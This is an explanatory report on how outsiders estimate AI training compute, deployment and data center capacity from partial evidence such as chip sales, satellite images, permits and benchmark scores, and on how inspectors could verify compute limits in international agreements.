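# Verifying AI training compute, deployment and incidents from incomplete observations

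## What is being measured, and why is it only partly visible?

AI companies train models on large collections of specialized chips. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Deployment* means running a trained model, for users or inside a company, and its scale can mean the number of users, the number of requests or the computing those requests use. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. People outside the companies cannot look up total training compute, the scale of deployment or the number of incidents, so they infer them from satellite images, chip sales, test scores, surveys, press reports and whatever the developers choose to publish.

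Large developers' average score for how much they disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies scored, but some firms clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training compute and use after release were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

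Regulators need training compute figures because several governments impose duties on models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the European Union (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles data on the industry, looked for models above the EU threshold in 2025 and found 33. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

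States considering agreements with one another also need these measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), observes that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. It describes this as a proxy, because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a rule aimed at the dangers themselves. Researchers need to combine the measurements. If incidents and use both rise tenfold, the technology has become no more harmful per use, but researchers cannot learn this from a count of incidents alone.

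### Chips, operations and utilization

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two abbreviations are often confused.

Chips also differ in speed, so the number of chips alone does not show how much computing power they provide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold and shipped, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak performance. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at peak on the 8-bit numbers now common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million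 H100e.

Chips run below the peak performance listed on their data sheets because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its *utilization*, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for large training runs. If a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization, multiplying the number of chips by the peak rate per chip, the utilization and the number of seconds gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.5 × 10^25 at 30% utilization and 2.6 × 10^25 at 50%, so an outsider who knew everything about the run except its utilization would still be unsure by a factor of 1.7.

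H100e is a poorer guide to deployment than to training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China. It has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but runs trained models about as well on some workloads, because running them depends heavily on memory speed. AI developers also use chips they don't own, renting much of their capacity from cloud companies on terms that are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

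### Coverage, sampling and measurement

Anyone who estimates a total from fragments starts with a list of data centers, models, conversations or press reports. Statisticians call this list the *sampling frame*, and anything missing from it cannot be sampled. *Coverage* is the share of the real total that the list includes. Epoch AI maintains a list of AI data centers, and on December 3, 2026 it estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval (a range that Epoch AI expects to contain the true value nine times in ten) of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. Most of the sites on the list are in the United States, and small or obscure sites tend to be missing.

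Sampling error comes from items on the list that nobody examined. Epoch AI's database of models uses a language model to fill in the number format that each developer used in training. Epoch AI reports that 4% of the answers were wrong on a validation set of 192 models. Nobody checked the remaining entries in the same way. If the 192 were a random draw, the error rate in the whole database could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and four times as many checks would roughly halve that range. Sampling error is the easiest error in this area to manage, because its size can be calculated from a formula and more checks reduce it.

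Other items are examined but measured badly. Analysts can estimate a data center's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI applied its model of evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A sharper photograph of the roof would not have corrected the estimate if the analyst had kept using the wrong model.

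### Why the missing part is different

An analyst with a tenth of the data can estimate the total by multiplying by ten only if the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Data about AI usually go missing for a reason, and that reason tends to be related to the quantity being measured. The resulting error is *selection bias*, in which the observed cases differ systematically from those missed.

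Public information covers some AI chips much better than others. Pilz and colleagues collected such information on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's capacity. The share was 20–37% for Nvidia's H100 family but under 4% for Google's own chips, TPUs. Their dataset held almost nine H100s for every TPU, whereas public estimates suggest that about as many TPUs as H100s were made. Nvidia sells to many customers and has reason to advertise their successes, while Google at that time used its chips in-house and had little to gain from announcing more than a few large systems. Pilz and colleagues give further reasons for the gaps. Companies hide their competitive position from rivals, or report only their biggest machines. Some announcements appear in languages that the search did not cover, and Chinese owners may avoid publicity for fear of American regulators,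 especially if they hold smuggled chips.

They nonetheless consider their data broadly representative, and for some purposes that seems right. Their coverage of Chinese computing stayed between 10% and 20% from 2020 to 2024, in line with the dataset as a whole. The data may therefore support a rough comparison of countries, but they would not support a comparison of Google with Nvidia's customers.

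Developers' disclosures are also uneven. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about the data and compute used to build a model. The most open companies were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Anyone who averaged the published figures for training compute would learn mostly about firms like these, and little about the laboratories whose models come nearest to the legal thresholds.

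A bigger dataset does not cure this. The clearest demonstration comes from outside AI, from a case where the truth later became available. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts of doses. One survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. The error of a simple average obeys an exact identity:

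error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n the number of responses, σ the spread of the true answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether it entered the data. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, and σ for a yes-or-no question is at most 0.5. A correlation of only 0.011 is then enough to produce an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that, at that level, an estimate from the 250,000 responses is no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. Meng, who devised the identity, warns in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018) that more data can make people more confident in a wrong answer. The survey's own margin of error was too small to see on a graph.

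*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that this framework leaves out other kinds of survey error and cannot show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The point about trends has some force, because a survey that is always ten points too high still gives the correct change from month to month. But the bias must stay constant, and in the Facebook survey it grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. AI datasets have a similar problem when their coverage changes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the coverage of its list of data centers at launch at about 15% of world capacity, from 13 American sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44%, from 86 sites. Using the list's growth to measure the growth of the world's computing would overstate it about threefold. Incident counts can be misread in the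 same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented reports are increasing, which could mean more harm or more reporting.

### Estimating a number and verifying a claim

Estimation works from data that can be incomplete even when nobody has lied, and it produces a number with a range around it. Verification starts from a claim, such as "we trained no model above the limit", that an *operator*, the party that runs the chips, makes to an *inspector*, the party that checks how the operator uses them. The operator may gain by misleading the inspector, and it can study the check in advance and arrange its activities to pass.

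An excellent estimate may therefore be useless for verification. When Epoch AI's list launched, the world had roughly 15 million H100e. Even an estimate within 10% of that total could leave up to 1.5 million H100e unaccounted for, which is 150 times the capacity that exceeded 10^25 FLOP in a month in the example above.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work accordingly. *Declared* computing is what the operator has reported to the inspecting body, and the inspector must check that the reports are true and that the activity in them keeps to the rules. *Undeclared* computing is what the operator has left out, whether in a known data center or in a hidden one. A rational violator picks whichever route offers the lowest *detection probability*, the chance that a check finds a violation that exists. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared clusters but only 20% of those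 in hidden ones, the whole system is worth about 20%. (Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions: the weakest route may be too expensive, or a violator may spread small violations over several.)

Two pieces of arithmetic recur throughout the subject. The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real inspection.

Suppose a share f of the records on a list breaks the rules, and an inspector examines n of them at random. Each check misses the violations with probability 1 − f, and all n miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

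1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 95%. With f = 0.1%, it falls to 26%, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. The formula assumes that the list is long, that the operator cannot predict or influence the draw, and that the inspector recognizes every violation checked. If inspectors recognize only half of the violations they check, the 95% in the first example drops to 78%. If the operator kept the offending records off the list, f is zero and the inspector has no chance of finding them, however large n is.

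The other calculation updates the inspector's belief after a check. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an operator has carried out a forbidden training run. A check would detect such a run three times in four, and its *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it flags activity that broke no rule, is zero. The check finds nothing. The probability of that result is 1/4 if the run took place and 1 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 36, or a probability of about 2.7%. An inspector who started at 50% would still be at 20%.

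The ratio also helps in judging the common claim that data are "consistent with" some hidden activity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. The strength of this evidence depends on how often customs records disagree by that much when there is no smuggling. Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent, so two clean reports based on the same satellite photograph count for little more than one. An operator who knows what the check looks for can produce a clean result whether or not the run took place, which pushes the ratio toward 1 and leaves the inspector's estimate at 10%.

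## How is a model's training compute estimated when the developer does not disclose it?

Developers of the largest models seldom publish their total training compute, but they often publish the model's size, the chips they used, a rough cost, or test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate compute from such details. An analyst can multiply the hardware's computing speed by the time it ran, count the operations the model's design requires, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. If the developer has published a total, Epoch AI records that instead.

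The total covers only the final training run. Most of it is usually *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If the developer started from an existing model, Epoch AI also includes that model's pretraining. The total excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which use a lot of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23% over slightly later periods.

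### Multiplying hardware by time

The hardware method needs four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip of the time. It did not specify the number format, which affects the estimate because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%. Multiplying the peak by the utilization and by the number of seconds in 2,500 days gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the number format alone could change the estimate fourfold, because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the format.

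Utilization is usually the missing figure. The standard range of 30–50% describes large runs in general, but some runs fall outside it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, using utilization that the developers measured stage by stage on the smaller one. The total is about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would give, largely because one long stage ran at 85%. Denain and Wu assume a lower range, 15–35%, for pretraining by Chinese developers. Those developers often use the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips.

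If the number of chips is unknown, training compute can be estimated from the cost of training. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would rent 15 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization and a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the $30 million, $2 and 40% figures are all guesses, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for this model.

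### Counting operations

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes two FLOP. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

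training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The calculation counts only active parameters because many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. If the developer trains on the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Epoch AI prefers this method to the hardware method when it has the inputs for both, because it doesn't require guessing the hardware's utilization.

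The factor of six is an approximation. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into lists of numbers. These tables held almost a third of the model's parameters, but a program looks values up in them without multiplying anything. On very long texts, the formula underestimates compute because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

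These errors are small compared with the error a missing input can cause. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, compares that model's training compute with that of Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It assumes that Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for the previous generation, Qwen3.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

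The Chinese company DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining also took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. Running at their 16-bit peak for the whole of that time, the chips could have performed

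(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilization of about 35%, which is ordinary for a large run. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilization would have estimated between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the result from counting operations.

Using the two methods together catches gross mistakes. Someone who forgot that V3 is a mixture of experts and counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the EU threshold of 10^25. To do that much computation, the chips would have had to run at about 630% of their peak, which is impossible. Agreement between the methods is much weaker evidence that the inputs are true, since DeepSeek supplied all of them.

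DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was only about 17%, or 23% with the lower 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800. An outsider who learned about the 8-bit training and applied the usual 30–50% utilization to the higher peak would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. Learning about the number format would have made the estimate worse unless the analyst also knew to lower the utilization.

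### Reading compute off test scores

When a developer withholds the model's size, its data and its hardware, outsiders can still test it. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In its simplest form the curve is

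score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

where C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which the score reaches 50%, and k determines how steeply the score rises. Solving for C gives

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The analyst enters the model's score on one benchmark, reads off an estimate of its training compute, C, repeats this for every other benchmark with a published score, and takes the median of the estimates.

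The method works badly near the ends of the curve. With k = 2, a value chosen only for illustration, a rise in the score from 50% to 51% raises the inferred compute by about 5%, while a rise from 98% to 99% more than doubles it. Scores on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved are therefore weak evidence of how much compute was used to train those models.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute, one at a time, and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Errors could be larger for closed models, which may differ systematically from the models with known compute used in the test.

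The curve also goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that this efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a curve fitted to models two years older than the one in question would overestimate its compute by a factor of 3 to 28. Epoch AI limits the problem by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others.

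Researchers who study how benchmark scores depend on compute have to leave out models whose compute was itself estimated from benchmark scores. These models lie close to the fitted curve by construction, so including them makes the relation look tighter and the sample larger without adding new observations. Epoch AI records the estimation method in its database so that users can filter such entries out. The estimates do less harm when used for other questions. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, it added 11 models with compute estimated from benchmarks, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the main results hardly changed.

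### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

All three methods date from a time when pretraining accounted for nearly all training compute. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more *reinforcement learning* (RL) effectively. In RL, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for its Grok 4 model as for Grok 3.

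Reinforcement learning (RL) makes operations harder to count because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer discards three attempts out of four, each token it keeps requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per active parameter. An outsider therefore needs to know how much text the model generated and how much the developer discarded. Many published figures leave RL out. *Limite 1B* omits it from the figure for its own model, and its figures for competing models don't all cover the same stages of training.

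Chip-hours are also hard to convert to training compute, because utilization figures for RL vary widely. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, while *Thomson* gives 56% for one RL stage. An analyst who knew an RL stage's chip-hours exactly could therefore still be wrong about its compute by a factor of ten.

The effect on benchmark estimates is at least as large. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, one model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, while another performs as well but costs $20 million and $2 million. A curve fitted to models of the first kind would overestimate the second model's compute about ninefold. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many tasks. Epoch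 AI does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also improve their scores by computing for longer before they answer.

*Synthetic data is* training data that a model generated, and *distillation* trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). An analyst can correctly count the operations in the student's training and still omit the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates based on benchmark scores overstate the student's own training compute, because the student performs better than that compute would predict.

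Epoch AI leaves open whether the teacher's compute should count, which is a question of definition. Counting all of it can include the same operations twice. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 in its last stage on outputs from its R1 model, which it had built on V3's pretraining, so adding R1's full compute to V3's would count that pretraining twice. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) explains that the Foundation Model Transparency Index's standard is for developers to disclose the compute used across all stages of the final model, to one significant figure. Two developers could meet that standard and still disagree about what belongs in the total.

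### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. For example, "±3x" means from a third of the estimate to three times it. The table applies the labels to a model with an estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The last column is based on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and does not come from Epoch AI.

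| Label | Typical case | 90% interval | Range around 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Chance that the true value exceeds 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Developer published the total, or only utilization is missing | ±3x | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 85% |
| Likely | Number format is ambiguous as well | ±10x | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 69% |
| Speculative | Hardware and training time are mostly guesses | ±31x | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 63% |

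An estimate at twice the legal threshold is thus fairly good evidence that a model crossed it if the estimate is labelled Confident. If it is labelled Speculative, the model is only slightly more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's staff choose the label by considering which inputs are missing, so the intervals are rules of thumb. The label also describes the least certain of three quantities (training compute, number of parameters and amount of data), so the compute may be better known than the label suggests.

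### What outsiders can say about the largest models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute. Leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so at 30–50% utilization the training run would have used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. The ends of this range differ by less than a factor of two, but the range doesn't account for the possibility that the leak was wrong. *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry because the inputs are second-hand.

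Two methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization of the chips' 16-bit peak, and the high ends give 7 × 10^26 at 50%. The benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10^25, which is below that whole range and about a quarter of its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gap is within the benchmark method's known error. Both methods put GPT-4.5 well above 10^25 FLOP, but the benchmark estimate is below 10^26, while the hardware estimate is above it unless the true value is near the low end.

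There is even less evidence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025). Epoch AI started from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, reasoned that Opus 4 must have used more compute, and estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It lists the model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate "Speculative". Outsiders can be fairly sure that Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 each used more than 10^25 FLOP, but they have no good way to tell which used more.

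The largest known training run is Grok 4's. xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's training resources and on xAI statements that Epoch AI calls vague. The two estimates are consistent only if the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit throughput, which is above the usual range, or 29% of their peak 8-bit throughput.

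In September 2026, more than a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the highest estimated training compute of any model. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a larger run should have appeared by then if the trend had held. The move from pretraining to RL may explain some of the pause, but missing data probably explain more. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 prominent AI systems and found no public compute estimate for any of the closed models in the sample released in 2026.

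### Counting models above a threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To find candidates, its staff reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. They then searched benchmark rankings for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed 10^25, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They searched Chinese rankings separately. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under 10^25. Because users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had more computing power than Meta, Epoch AI judged that the two models had passed the threshold.

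This kind of search finds models that perform well. It would probably miss a low-scoring model that a little-known developer trained inefficiently with 10^25 FLOP, and it cannot find a model that its developer never announced.

Of the 33 entries, Epoch AI rated nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, only an argument that the model must have passed the threshold given its performance and its developer's resources. Epoch AI cites a total published by the developer for only one model, Inflection-2. It could not rule out that 22 further models also passed the threshold. Some of these have intervals that include the threshold, so the count could rise or fall considerably even if no one trains another model.

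Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4 was the only other model on the mid-2025 list with an estimate above that level. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection was about 10 under less favorable assumptions and about 80 under more favorable ones. Checking it will require estimates for closed models released in 2026, which Costa found missing.

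### Which models and figures are missing

Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, according to *Inclusion*. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and poorer for specialized fields such as audio. Epoch AI usually adds prominent models within days of release, but others can take months. It also finds it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites, although it thinks this matters little for the largest models.

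Compute estimates are less complete for models below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. It classed 156 of them as notable, its label for models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best of their time at some task. Of these 156, only 84 had a specific compute estimate. A count of notable models with estimates would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the 324.

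No consistent data series tracks the share of developers that disclose training compute, but most of the available measures have declined. The number of notable models with known compute, whether published or estimated, has fallen slightly since 2021. In 2023 it was 44 out of 70, or 63%. Epoch AI attributes the fall mostly to gaps in its data, which exist partly because leading developers publish fewer details. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. It notes that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. But those three items are the main inputs to the hardware method and the count of operations, so without them analysts have to rely on leaks, costs and benchmark scores.

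All 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a compute estimate, but only 8 of the 27 closed ones did. The sample is a selection and cannot give a rate for the industry, but one would expect this pattern, since anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a result on a widely used measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. Because the number of notable models with compute estimates had grown faster than the total since 2010, Epoch AI's projections from 2025 imply that the share with known compute would rise to 90% by 2030, compared with 30% among the closed models in Costa's sample.

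## What do satellite images and public records show about AI data centers?

When a developer keeps its chip count secret, researchers may still be able to make a rough estimate from the building that houses the chips. Epoch AI's hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, drew on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI also maintains a public database of AI data centers, with estimates of each site's power and computing capacity. In late November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of *IT power*, the electrical power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

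In Epoch AI's database, a data center is one or more buildings that are near each other (usually within 10 kilometers), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI. With some exceptions, Epoch AI lists only sites that open in 2024 or later, and it adds a planned site only after construction has started.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other organizations' databases, and then looks for the buildings in satellite images. After its staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany,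 Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so analysts look for three kinds of equipment around it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, where their fans are visible. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form rows of rectangular boxes along the building. A substation connects the site to the electrical grid. In the United States, the substation is typically an open gray lot full of metal frames and cables, but in China and the Gulf states it may be inside a separate building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

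Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and one recent image of that quality can cost anywhere from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could find data centers from satellite images alone, because the buildings are too generic. Analysts therefore draw their samples largely from sites that somebody has already written about.

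Permits provide some information that satellite images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough backup power to carry the site's peak load, in which case the generators' total capacity gives an estimate of that load. However, Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Only some local governments put these documents online, and the rules vary even more between countries.

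### From cooling units to electrical power

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in an image: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The estimate for a building is then

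IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula divides by an overhead factor because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has evidence for another value.

Epoch AI tested the first step, estimating cooling capacity, on a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit figure equals 211.7 MW, less than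 1% from the model's result. The permit confirms the building's cooling capacity but not its IT power, because it provides no check on the division by overhead.

Such close agreement is probably not typical. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating conditions the designers chose. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another reference value, such as a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same reference data after finding larger errors, so this range may overstate the model's accuracy on new cases.

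Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is a factor of about 1.5, much narrower than the factor of three Epoch AI gives for its most confident estimates of training compute.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI made this mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was obviously impossible. If the mistake had made the estimate only 50% too high, the result would have looked plausible.

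Combining several kinds of evidence gives some protection against errors in any one of them. For Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources on the total facility power of each building. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were estimates from the cooling model or the number of chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The agreement between the two kinds of source gives the figure some support, because a miscounted fan would affect the cooling estimate but not a company's own report. If several of the direct reports are based on the same building plans, however, they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

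### From electrical power to chips

If the owner has disclosed how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI can skip the cooling model and calculate the power from the chips. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

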